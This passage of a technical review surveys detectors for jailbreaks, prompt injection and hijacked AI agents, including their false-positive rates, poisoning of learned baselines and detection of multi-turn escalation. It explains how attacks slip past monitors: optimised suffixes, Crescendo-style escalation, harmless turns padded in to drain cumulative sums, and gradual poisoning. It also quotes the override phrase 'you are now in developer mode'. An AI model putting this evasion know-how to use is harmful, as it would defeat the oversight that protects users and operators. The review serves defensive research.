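A threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts flagged 12% to 27% of real ones. One reason is that Dolly also supplies many of MTK's benign references, so new Dolly prompts get unusually low scores. Raising the threshold to suit real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% but lowered recall. On Llama 2, MTK caught 39 of 42 GCG prompts with the Dolly threshold, close to the original result, but only 18 with the new one. Vicuna's relatively high recall in the last column is overstated, because the detector flagged 2% of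 benign prompts there rather than 1%.

MTK misses some attacks almost completely, which the averages don't show. One of them, SAA, combines a fixed template with an optimised suffix. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.92 against SAA but caught only one of 500 prompts at the 5% setting. On Llama 2, it caught 11% of the prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The attack prompts' scores were clustered just below the threshold, higher than those of most benign prompts but not higher than the few that determine the threshold.

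MTK has trouble identifying SAA prompts as harmful. On three of the four models, they had fewer harmful references near them than ordinary benign prompts did. When Tehabsim and colleagues removed the suffix from a more varied set of SAA prompts, recall rose from 11% to 94% on Llama 2 and from 1% to 97% on Llama 3. The suffix apparently moves the prompt closer to benign ones.

The choice of references also matters. On Mistral, redrawing them at random changed recall on one fixed set of SAA prompts from 0% to 100%. On Llama 3, replacing 200 harmful references with SAA-like prompts raised recall on SAA from 0.2% to 100%, with slightly worse detection of other attacks. On Mistral, the same replacement cut average recall on the other attacks from 47% to under 10% and did not improve recall on SAA. The random draws supplied with the published code ranked first or second among about 50 on every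 model, so other developers who follow the same recipe can expect somewhat worse results.

Tehabsim and colleagues also trained a supervised classifier on the activations of the same 1,600 references. It had higher average recall than MTK on three of the four models at the 1% setting, and lower average recall on three of the four at 5%. MTK's tracking of ranks across layers therefore has no clear advantage over this much simpler method.

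### Odd construction without harmful intent

A detector can also include harmful requests in its baseline. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) examined JBShield, a defence that checks a model's activations for two learned concepts, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking. They then proposed replacing it with Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which is based on Mahalanobis distance.

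RTV starts from the "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. It measures the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations for a prompt's last five tokens in three layers, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. Derya and Sunar fitted one mean and covariance matrix to 100 harmless prompts and another to 100 plainly harmful ones, with Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearer group:

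$$M(x) = \min\bigl(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\; d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\bigr)$$

The 15 numbers were mostly positive for harmless prompts, strongly negative for harmful ones, and close to zero for a set of jailbreaks that had defeated JBShield. A single mean for both groups could have been close to those jailbreaks and made them look normal. With separate groups, the median score was 2.7 for both harmless and plainly harmful prompts, and 7.1 for the jailbreaks.

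The equal scores for harmless and harmful prompts are deliberate, because RTV detects oddly constructed requests and relies on the model to refuse plainly harmful ones. RTV makes sense as an addition to a model that refuses reliably, but would give little protection to one that doesn't. FrameShield, the detector in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), takes a similar approach. It separates how a prompt frames its request from what the request is for, and compares only the framing with that of about 1,200 benign prompts.

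Derya and Sunar tested RTV on Llama 3 8B with 50 prompts for each of nine standard attacks, at a threshold meant to give 5% false positives. RTV caught every prompt from five of the attacks, including requests translated into Zulu or encoded as strings of letters and digits. Recall was 96% on jailbreaks collected from the internet, 88% on GCG and 72% on AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable jailbreak templates. Recall was only 58% on PAIR, in which a language model writes natural-sounding prompts. Derya and Sunar say this is because the activations for PAIR prompts are close to those for harmless ones.

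On the same model, RTV caught all 50 of its SAA prompts, while MTK caught one in 500. These results are not directly comparable because the thresholds came from different data. But they show that the same attack can look normal or abnormal in the same model, depending on which features of the activations a detector keeps.

RTV's false-positive rate is also less certain than MTK's. RTV's harmless test prompts came from the same curated collection as its baseline, and Derya and Sunar set the threshold using the same prompts they had used to fit the distances. Both choices tend to make false alarms look rarer than they would be in use. Derya and Sunar tested no other model, and RTV's calibration stays fixed as users' prompts change. Neither RTV nor MTK was designed to follow an attack across several turns of a conversation.

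### Closeness to known bad prompts

The semantic codebook in Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, reverses the comparison. It stores the embeddings of 13,811 known bad prompts in English and gives each new prompt $x$ its highest cosine similarity to any of them:

$$s(x) = \max_{c \in C} \cos\bigl(f(x), f(c)\bigr)$$

Here $C$ is the codebook and $f$ is a multilingual text-embedding model. A high score now indicates danger, so a prompt unlike anything in the codebook passes, however strange it is. This method is closer to an antivirus scanner than to an anomaly detector, although it can detect reworded or translated copies of prompts in the codebook.

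On a collection of mostly standard attack templates, the codebook had an AUROC of 0.993 in English and 0.85 to 0.88 after translation into Russian, Chinese or Arabic. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 92% of the English attacks. On two more varied collections, the AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.70. At the same false-positive rate, the codebook caught 23% of the English attacks in one of them and 3% in the other, where translation raised the share caught to 6% at most.

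A bigger codebook can increase both recall and false positives, because an extra entry can raise the highest similarity of any prompt, harmful or harmless, but never lower it. In one English test at a loose threshold, using the full codebook instead of a quarter of it raised recall from 95% to 98% and false positives from 63% to 80%.

A codebook and an anomaly detector such as RTV could each catch some attacks that the other misses. The codebook can catch a plainly harmful request that RTV classifies as normal, and RTV can catch a strange encoding that nobody has catalogued. A new jailbreak in fluent prose could still get past both, because it doesn't resemble the stored attacks and isn't oddly constructed.

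Labelled examples improve detection more than the choice between these comparisons does. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) first trains the embedding to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, then scores new prompts by their distance from representative points. This method was 94.1% accurate on one benchmark and 80.5% accurate on a harder one, while a classifier using the same embedding reached 94.4% and 82.2%. Distance works almost as well as a classifier once the embedding has been trained on labelled examples, but the detector then depends on known attacks.

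### When benign text changes form

An agent's detector must also screen tool outputs, which look quite unlike chat prompts. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen supervised prompt-injection detectors on two collections of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task with no attack present, so every output was benign.

The false-positive rate ranged from 0% to over 90% depending on the detector, and a detector's results on ordinary prose did not predict it. ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 67% of τ-bench's. PIGuard, another detector, gave its highest possible score to a record containing only the message "Password updated."

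Even a modest false-positive rate can disrupt many agent tasks, because one blocked output can stop a task. ProtectAI v2 would have interrupted 69% of the AgentDojo tasks, which averaged only three or four tool outputs each.

Much of the problem comes from format. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20% to 7% with almost no loss of recall. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) likewise found that changes in format, such as wrapping a prompt to look like a tool's output, mainly increased false alarms on benign text. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem if benign text already gets the highest scores. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), keeping ProtectAI v2's false positives to 1% on outside documents required the maximum threshold, at which the detector missed at least 98% of injections.

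Detectors work much better when they are trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. One such detector, Horizon-Labs, flagged less than 1% of benign outputs in both collections. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 82% of AgentDojo's injections and all of τ-bench's. Liu found no copies of the test attacks in its training data, so training on text in the same format probably explains much of its success.

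These error rates come from supervised detectors, so they are weak evidence of the rates MTK or RTV would have on tool outputs. But MTK and RTV also depend on their calibration data, since any threshold set on one kind of benign text can fail on another. MTK's false-positive rate more than doubled on every model when the benign text changed from tidy prompts to real ones, and switching to tool outputs would be a much bigger change.

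A one-class detector may be even more exposed. Labelled examples can teach a supervised detector that brackets and field names don't indicate an attack. A detector fitted only to chat prompts has no such examples, so it is likely to treat an unfamiliar format as a large deviation. With MTK, the direction of the error is harder to predict, because a record far from all the references could get normal or abnormal ranks depending on which references are slightly closer.

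A developer can add tool outputs to the baseline without collecting any attacks, for instance by replaying known tasks as Liu did. But a baseline that covers many formats also makes it easier for an attack to look normal. If the detector computes a single embedding for a long record, one injected sentence may barely change it.

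## A baseline that keeps learning from new traffic

A developer who adds tool outputs to a baseline will have to update it when the tools change. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* measured what happens to detectors without such updates. The researchers kept the detectors' thresholds fixed and hid the names of more and more tools in simulated agent runs, so that a growing share of calls went to tools the detectors did not know. When all the tools were unfamiliar, the false-positive rate had risen from 19% to 66% for a simple classifier and from 4.5% to 74% for a small recurrent network. But when the researchers also hid tool names at random during training, the recurrent network's rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

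A detector that reads the embedding of each step handles new tool names better, because the embedding model can place an unfamiliar tool near similar ones. But it still became less accurate when the agents' field of work changed. In three new fields its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%, and in two others its recall fell from 80% to 62% and 35%. Resetting thresholds on 200 unlabelled runs from the new field only partly helped. The simple classifier still flagged 22% to 31% of normal runs, and the recurrent network caught only 12% to 27% of attacks when attacks made up 2% of runs. These are all supervised detectors, so the figures for one-class detectors may differ.

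A baseline that learns from new traffic usually learns from whatever the detector has accepted as normal, because nobody has time to label that traffic. Anyone who supplies traffic therefore has some influence over what later counts as normal. Even without an attacker, if a misbehaving program keeps running, its behaviour can become part of its own baseline. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) calls this "baseline normalisation" and warns that adaptive methods may become less sensitive to persistent anomalies.

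Designers of detectors often don't address poisoning, the deliberate contamination of training data. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026), which uses a language model to investigate intrusions, rules it out by assuming that the baseline data comes from a trusted environment.

### How far accepted traffic can drag the mean

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses how much influence an attacker can gain over a very simple detector by poisoning its data. The detector stores a mean $c$ and a radius $r$, and flags any item $x$ for which $\lVert x - c \rVert > r$. Each accepted item moves the mean a little, flagged items have no effect, and the radius never changes.

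A detector that starts with $n$ clean items and remembers everything gives each new item less weight than the one before:

$$c_{i+1} = c_i + \frac{1}{n+i}\,(x - c_i)$$

A detector that forgets keeps the weight at $1/n$, as if each new item replaced an average old one:

$$c_{i+1} = c_i + \frac{1}{n}\,(x - c_i)$$

Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful item $A$ that lies outside the radius. If $a$ is the direction from the starting mean $c_0$ to $A$, with length 1, the displacement after $i$ items is

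$$D_i = \frac{(c_i - c_0)\cdot a}{r}$$

Dividing by $r$ expresses the displacement in radii. For example, an item 1.5 radii from the starting mean becomes acceptable once the displacement reaches 0.5.

The attacker's best strategy is to send items that lie exactly on the boundary in the direction of $A$. Anything further out would be flagged and wasted, and anything closer would move the mean less. If the attacker supplies all the traffic, the displacement is

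$$D_i \le \ln\Bigl(1+\frac{i}{n}\Bigr) \quad\text{(remembers everything)}, \qquad D_i = \frac{i}{n} \quad\text{(forgets)}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, the attacker needs roughly this many items:

| Displacement needed | Detector that forgets | Detector that remembers everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 180 | 197 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | 147,000 |

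A long memory therefore protects well against attacks that lie far from normal, but hardly at all against those just outside the boundary. It also slows legitimate learning. If a detector has averaged 100,000 items and its users then change their habits permanently, the mean needs another 100,000 items to get halfway to the new normal. Kloft and Laskov say that remembering everything essentially defeats the purpose of online learning.

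Changing which item the baseline forgets makes only a limited difference. Kloft and Laskov tried removing the stored item most similar to each new one, which should preserve the baseline's variety. The displacement still grew in proportion to the number of attack items, and it grew faster in spaces with more dimensions. Text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so this rule is unlikely to protect a baseline built from them.

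### Why a small share of the traffic has a ceiling

An attacker rarely supplies all the traffic. Suppose that each item the forgetting detector learns from has a probability $v$ of coming from the attacker, and that the others are normal items whose average is still at the starting mean. An attack item on the boundary pushes the mean forward by $1/n$ radii. A normal item pulls it back by $D/n$ on average, because it lies $D$ radii behind the current mean. The expected displacement therefore changes with each item by

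$$\frac{v - (1-v)\,D}{n}$$

Each attack point pushes the mean by the same amount, because the detector rejects anything beyond one radius, but normal traffic pulls the mean back harder the further it has moved. The two effects balance at a displacement of $D = v/(1-v)$, and Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts.

An attacker with 5% of the training traffic can move the mean by at most 0.053 radii. The limit is 0.25 radii with 20% of the traffic and one radius with 50%. If $n$ is 1,000 and the attacker has 20%, the mean gets halfway to the limit after about 870 items and 99% of the way after about 5,800.

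The ceiling applies to the average displacement, and the actual mean fluctuates around that average. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $v = 0.05$, the paper's formula allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.02 radii, which is not negligible next to a ceiling of 0.053. A patient attacker could wait for a favourable fluctuation. A larger $n$ makes the fluctuations smaller.

The proof also requires normal traffic to stay centred on the starting mean, but developers update baselines precisely when normal traffic moves. If it drifts 0.3 radii towards the attack, the same balance of push and pull implies that an attacker with 5% of the traffic can expect a total displacement of about 0.35 radii.

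Another condition is that the detector keeps accepting normal items. As the mean moves, normal items on the far side fall outside the radius and no longer pull it back. If an attacker sent 20% of all traffic and the detector rejected half of the normal items, the attacker's share of the items it learned from would rise to a third, and the ceiling would rise from 0.25 to at least 0.5.

Kloft and Laskov's answer is to watch the false-positive rate. When it exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the operator reloads a safe earlier baseline and pauses learning. The ceiling then becomes

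$$\frac{v + \alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}$$

With $v = 0.05$ and a limit of 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly above the original 0.053.

The radius must also stay fixed. Kloft and Laskov warn that attackers could target the radius if the detector learned it. A Mahalanobis detector that regularly refits its covariance has a similar weakness, because the covariance determines how far from the mean an item can lie before the detector flags it.

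Nearest-neighbour detectors lack this protection because they do not average. If the detector accepts any item within a distance $\theta$ of a stored one, an attacker can place one item at distance $\theta$ from the baseline, the next at distance $\theta$ from that one, and so on. Reaching a target ten steps away takes about ten items, however large the baseline is. If the detector requires ten close neighbours instead of one, the attacker still needs only about a hundred items.

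### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov checked the theory on 2,950 normal requests to a web server and 20 kinds of attack on web software. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, and set the radius so that the detector flagged 0.1% of normal requests.

All the attacks lay outside the boundary, but only by 0.06 to 0.18 radii. The formula implies that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the training traffic, depending on the attack, to get it accepted. The highest share was for the attack furthest out, which exploits a flaw in Microsoft's web server. In simulations, poisoning failed when the attacker had 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

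The theory therefore predicted the outcome well for this detector. But a ceiling of 0.053 radii protects only against attacks further out than that, which may not be enough in other uses. Many of the harmful agent actions in earlier sections were hardly further from normal than ordinary actions were, and a poisoner would need very little traffic to shift the baseline by that much.

One detector held 250 requests and, each time it added a new one, dropped the stored request most similar to it. An attacker with full control of the traffic never needed more than about 88 poisoned requests to get an attack accepted, and needed almost none for some attacks.

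### Slow contamination over several weeks

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that monitored traffic volumes on Abilene, a research network, for signs of a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a target with data. The detector learned the mean of normal traffic and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions that accounted for most of its variation. It flagged any measurement with a large component outside those directions.

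The attacker poisons it by sending extra traffic in varying amounts along the route of the planned flood. The variation on that route grows until PCA treats it as one of the main directions of normal traffic, so the flood no longer stands out. In the invented example at the start, a few attacks in the baseline inflated its variance in the same way.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. An attacker who could see only the traffic at the point of entry raised the miss rate to 28% by increasing the average traffic on the affected links by 10%. With 20% extra traffic, the detector performed close to chance.

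An attacker can also spread the poisoning over many weeks, which Rubinstein and colleagues call the "Boiling Frog" method. In their experiment, the operator retrained the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything the detector flagged. The attacker began with a little extra traffic and increased it each week, so each new detector learned to accept slightly more than the last. When the attacker raised average traffic on the links by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed over 70%.

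Removing flagged traffic did little to stop this. At the slower growth rates, the detector rejected only about 5% of the poisoned traffic each week. At 15% growth a week, it rejected much more at first, but after about a month the rejection rate fell to the same level because the detector had learned from the poisoned traffic it had missed.

The multi-week results come from simulated traffic that stayed the same each week apart from the poisoning. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real data, but it changed so much that the PCA detector did not work consistently from week to week even without an attack. Weekly retraining therefore left the detector open to poisoning and was still too slow to keep up with real changes.

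Their defence, also called Antidote, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. A few extreme values cannot change this measure much. For example, the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have a standard deviation of 1.4 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker changes the last value to 20, the standard deviation rises to 8.3, but the median absolute deviation stays at 1. Antidote looks for the directions in which the median absolute deviation is largest, and it also uses medians to set the centre and the threshold.

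Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on the robust model, Antidote, which protected nearly all routes through the network. In one example with 35% poisoning, the main direction found by ordinary PCA swung sharply towards the attacker's route, while Antidote's moved noticeably less. Without poisoning, the two detectors had almost the same error rates. Robust statistics restored much of the detection lost to poisoning, but the attacker still had some influence on the model.

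This drawback could be worse for AI agents. A robust method gives little or no weight to rare behaviour, and calls to a legitimate new tool are rare at first. If only 5% of an agent's calls go to the new tool, the medians will barely change, and the detector may keep flagging those calls until they become common.

Some systems are also harder to poison than others. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied detectors that learn by compressing and rebuilding normal data from industrial control systems. An attacker could poison these detectors too, but they were more robust than detectors in other fields.

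### Checking each update

Most of the evidence on these safeguards comes from network security and spam filtering. The agent experiments above tested ways to keep a detector up to date, but not ways to protect its updates from an attacker, so the case for using these safeguards on AI agents is inferred rather than tested.

A simple precaution is to delay updates. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new traffic for a period such as 24 hours before the detector learns from it, so that investigators have time to remove traffic from any attack they discover. The weekly schedule in the Abilene study shows that delay is not enough by itself. Delay is useful mainly because it gives the operator a batch of data to test before accepting the update.

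One test is to run the updated detector on normal items that the operator trusts and has kept out of training. Kloft and Laskov did this with 500 web requests and found that a limit of 0.5% false positives, five times the usual rate, was high enough to avoid needless interruptions. An attacker could exploit the limit by deliberately pushing false positives above it, which would make the operator pause learning and leave the baseline out of date.

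*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes another test, which protects a spam filter using a set of labelled emails that includes known spam. The defence trains the filter with and without each new message, compares the two versions on the labelled emails, and discards the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse. This stopped all the attacks that filled messages with ordinary words to make the filter block legitimate mail. When there was no attack, the defence lowered the share of legitimate mail classified correctly from 98% to 95% and raised the share of spam classified correctly from 80% to 87%.

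Testing items one at a time would miss slow poisoning of a mean, because with $n = 1{,}000$ no single item moves the mean by more than 0.001 radii. For an agent, a developer could instead replay a fixed set of known attacks after each batch and reject the update if the detector catches fewer of them. This test could still miss a loss of sensitivity to other attacks.

A frozen reference set helps detect changes that are too slow to show up between consecutive updates. If the mean moves 0.01 radii a day, a limit of 0.05 radii a day will never trigger an alert, but a limit of 0.25 radii from a frozen starting point will trigger one on the 26th day. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes checking current input embeddings against a trusted "golden" reference in this way, but does not test it.

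The comparison shows that the baseline has moved but not what moved it. According to the same proposal, a product launch can shift a system's inputs just as an attacker can. Someone therefore has to review the change. If they approve it, they need a new reference, which a patient attacker may already have influenced.

Attackers can also target the tools that look for drift. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) describes attacks on a system in which a classifier labels software as harmful or harmless, and people inspect the 500 files that a drift detector ranks as least like the training data. An attack succeeded only if a harmful file passed the classifier and stayed out of those 500. The attackers planted harmless files that carried a hidden pattern, then added the same pattern to malware.

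More poisoning sometimes made this attack less successful. The drift detector learns to rebuild each file from its embedding, so it has to keep the poisoned files distinguishable from one another. As their number grew, the space near the centre of the harmless files became too crowded, and the detector moved files with the pattern further out, where inspectors were more likely to see them. This gives some protection, but it comes from the detector's design, and a plain running mean doesn't provide it.

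### Limiting each source's share

Because the expected displacement cannot exceed $v/(1-v)$, one possible defence is to limit how much any one source can contribute to training. To keep the expected displacement below $D$, an attacker's share $v$ must stay below $D/(1+D)$, which is about 9% for a displacement of 0.1 radii. Kloft and Laskov note that even 5% of traffic could be expensive to produce on a busy website, but they do not consider a traffic limit sufficient protection by itself.

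Such a limit has to apply over short periods. If an attacker supplies 90% of the 500 items that a detector with $n = 1{,}000$ learns overnight, the expected displacement is 0.44 radii. This is well above the ceiling for a steady 20% share, even if the attacker's share over the whole week is below 20%. The limit also has to apply to each person rather than each account, because an attacker with twenty accounts at 1% each has 20% of the traffic.

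The limit is hardest to apply when the agent itself is the suspect. If a developer gives each agent its own baseline to allow for its role, that agent supplies all the traffic that defines its normal behaviour, so $v = 1$ and there is no ceiling. Pooling many agents reduces each one's share, but if they all run the same model and it has a hidden tendency, their traffic may shift together.

This may matter to few developers so far. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that detecting slow drift requires a behavioural baseline that lasts across sessions, which current frameworks for deploying agents do not provide.

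## Conversations that escalate one turn at a time

An attacker can leave the baseline alone and change the behaviour gradually, so that no single step crosses the threshold. In a multi-turn jailbreak, a user starts with harmless questions and makes each request slightly bolder than the last. A conversation might begin with the history of a weapon, move on to how people made it at the time, and end with a request for instructions. In Crescendo, a well-known attack of this kind, the model's earlier answers make the next request look like a natural continuation. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin et al., 2026) cites a 98% success rate for Crescendo against GPT-4, an older model.

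### Adding up small excesses

A detector can catch such a conversation by combining evidence across turns. The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total $G$ of how far each turn's score $s_t$ exceeds an allowance $k$:

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + s_t - k), \qquad G_0 = 0$$

The alarm sounds when $G_t$ reaches a limit $A$. Take an invented conversation with $k = 0.5$ and $A = 2.5$:

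| Turn | Score | Score minus k | Total G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

A detector with a single-turn threshold of 3 would flag none of these turns, but the cumulative sum raises an alarm at turn five.

Behaviour that averages less than $k$ leaves no lasting total. With $k = 0.5$, scores of 0.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0, 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0, and the conversation could continue like this for a very long time without an alarm. Without the floor at zero, twenty harmless turns scoring 0.2 each would bring the total to −6, and an attacker's later high-scoring turns would have to cancel that out before the total rose above zero.

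An attacker can still exploit the subtraction by adding harmless turns. If a turn scoring 0 follows each of the first four turns in the table, the final total is only 1.1.

The choice of $k$ matters most in long conversations. SafeDream sets it to the average score of benign conversations, so the total for a benign conversation is as likely to rise as to fall and will eventually reach any limit by chance. If benign scores vary around $k$ with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total reaches 2.5 after about 40 turns on average. Setting $k$ 0.25 above the benign average extends this to more than 900 turns but slows the detector's response to attacks. SafeDream's main test would be unlikely to reveal this problem, because its conversations averaged only about five turns.

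### About one turn of warning

SafeDream reads the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, before the model answers each message. It measures them along five directions linked to refusal, adds 64 learned features, and passes the result to a small network that estimates a risk $r$ between 0 and 1. Yan and colleagues trained this network on answers that three safety classifiers had labelled. The score that enters the cumulative sum is the log-odds of the risk:

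$$s_t = \ln\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}$$

A risk of 0.5 gives a score of 0, 0.9 gives 2.2, and 0.99 gives 4.6, so one blatant request can add a lot at once.

When the total is high but still below $A$, SafeDream also simulates the next three turns, eight times with messages from known attacks and eight times with harmless ones. If the attack messages increase the total much more than the harmless ones, SafeDream raises the alarm early.

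The table gives results for three collections of multi-turn attacks. The warning is the average number of turns between the alarm and the model's first harmful answer.

| Collection | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 0.91 | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | 0.91 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 turns |
| SafeMTData | 0.92 | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 turns |

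Five detectors that judge each turn separately raised their alarms an average of 0.07 to 0.89 turns after the harmful answer. Alarm timing depends on what counts as harmful, and these figures require two of the three classifiers to label an answer harmful. If one is enough, SafeDream's alarm on XGuard-Train comes an average of 1.53 turns after the harmful answer, although the other methods listed are later still.

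The cumulative sum mainly reduces false alarms. Removing it raised recall on XGuard-Train to 93.8% and lengthened the warning to 1.49 turns, but also raised the false-positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%. Simulating futures contributes more to the early warning, which fell to 0.53 turns without it, while recall fell to 75.4%.

The false-positive rates would probably be higher in real use. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a benign conversation on the same topic as each attack, and replaced any in which a labelling classifier flagged a turn. Matching the topics prevents the detector from relying on topic alone, but replacing the flagged conversations removes the borderline ones most likely to cause false alarms. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes its own generated conversations as uniformly polished and free of the emotional or adversarial-looking content found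 in real traffic, so it calibrates its detector on real conversations.

A cumulative sum also works only if each turn carries some signal. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran the test on 6,000 conversations in which attackers spread a harmful request over four polite turns. The monitor caught only 12% of the successful jailbreaks and flagged 15% of the conversations that did not end in one. The turn scores stayed in the benign range, so there was no steady excess to add up.

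### How averaging hides persistence

A developer might instead average the turn scores, perhaps giving later turns more weight. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, shows why this fails against a persistent attacker. If every turn has the same score $s$, then for any weights $w_i$

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s}{\sum_i w_i} = s$$

Twenty suspicious turns therefore score the same as one. With a threshold of 0.7, an attacker who scores 0.5 on every turn can continue indefinitely.

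Corll's alternative starts from the highest turn score and adds to it:

$$\text{score} = \min\Bigl(1,\; \max_i s_i + 0.45\,\frac{m}{n} + \text{bonuses}\Bigr)$$

Here $m$ of the $n$ user turns match a list of suspicious text patterns, such as "you are now in developer mode". The bonuses apply when a conversation matches several categories of pattern, when scores keep rising, or when the user repeats nearly the same message. Four turns that each score 0.5 now give 0.95, well above the threshold.

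This formula still partly has the problem with averages, because $m/n$ is itself an average. Twenty matching turns out of twenty score no higher than four out of four, and harmless turns lower the ratio. Without bonuses, a pattern worth 0.3 reaches the threshold only if it appears in at least 89% of turns. Most of the attacks the formula missed used only such low-value patterns and did not repeat them often enough. The rest began with harmless turns.

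In the test, the formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 benign conversations, nearly all of which were real chats. The false-positive rate is more informative than the recall, because Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from sentences that fit the detector's own pattern categories. On SafeMTData, where SafeDream caught about 90% of attacks, the formula caught none. Those attacks use deliberately innocent wording, so the patterns score every turn zero.

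### A state carried from turn to turn

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, replace the fixed formula with a learned one. DeepContext embeds each user message and passes the embedding to a gated recurrent unit, the same type of network that reads plans in Trajectory Guard. After each turn, the network updates a state of 2,048 numbers by moving each one part of the way from its old value towards a proposed new value:

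$$\text{new} = \text{old} + z\,(\text{proposed} - \text{old})$$

The network computes a separate fraction $z$ for each number in the state. If $z$ is 0.1, the number moves a tenth of the way toward its proposed new value, so it stays close to its old one. A classifier then uses both the state and the current message, so it can still react to a single blatant request. Unlike a cumulative sum, which treats every excess alike, this network can learn which earlier turns matter.

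Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on about 437,000 labelled sequences and tested it on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 benign conversations.

| Detector | F1 | Recall | Precision | Average turn of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 4.24 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 5.83 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 3.12 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 8.00 |

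DeepContext's precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 3.5%. Albrethsen and colleagues say Azure Prompt Shield's recall is low because commercial services often judge prompts in isolation. The average turn at which detectors flag an attack is a poor basis for comparing them, because a detector that finds only the obvious attacks can have a low average, as Qwen3Guard does. The average also doesn't show whether the alarm came before the harmful answer.

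Giving a language model the whole conversation did not solve the problem. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier with 12 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.42 on the full history and 0.51 on only the last five turns. GPT-5 nano's F1 was 0.58 on the full history and 0.65 on the last five turns. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that harmless earlier turns dilute the signal, much as normal steps dilute a bad step when a plan's steps are averaged.

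The comparison probably favours DeepContext. Its developers work for the company Highflame and tested it against competing products. Some test conversations came from the same collections as the training data, though the examples were different. The attacks were also longer, with a median of seven turns compared with four for the benign conversations, and a recurrent network can learn to count turns.

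Conversation length can be a serious confound. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) point out that every gradual attack in CoSafe, one of the collections used to train DeepContext, has three user turns, while every other conversation has one, so counting turns alone gives an AUROC of 1.0. In their own test with conversations of equal length, a smaller version of Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.997 on human-written attacks, so Qwen3Guard's poor result against DeepContext may not apply elsewhere.

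### Rising scores and high totals

A conversation about a sensitive subject can have fairly high risk scores throughout without becoming more dangerous. *HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026), which diverts suspicious requests to a decoy model, therefore also measures the trend in scores across turns. It divides each turn's score by the threshold, so a value of 1 or more triggers an alarm. The first test used 14 escalating attacks and 30 benign conversations, all written by the language model GLM-5.3.

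The average value in the attacks rose from 0.94 on the first turn to 1.51 on the fifth, while the benign average stayed between 0.92 and 0.99. Flagging any conversation with a turn at 1 or above caught every attack but also flagged 73% of benign conversations, and the rule based on accumulated risk flagged 97%. Jin then fitted a straight line to each conversation's values and flagged the conversation if the line rose by at least 0.05 per turn and the last value was at least 1.1. This caught all 14 attacks and flagged only two of the 30 benign conversations.

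*TRACE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model trained to detect manipulative framing. The model flagged warning signs in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns in attacks, but in almost no benign turns.

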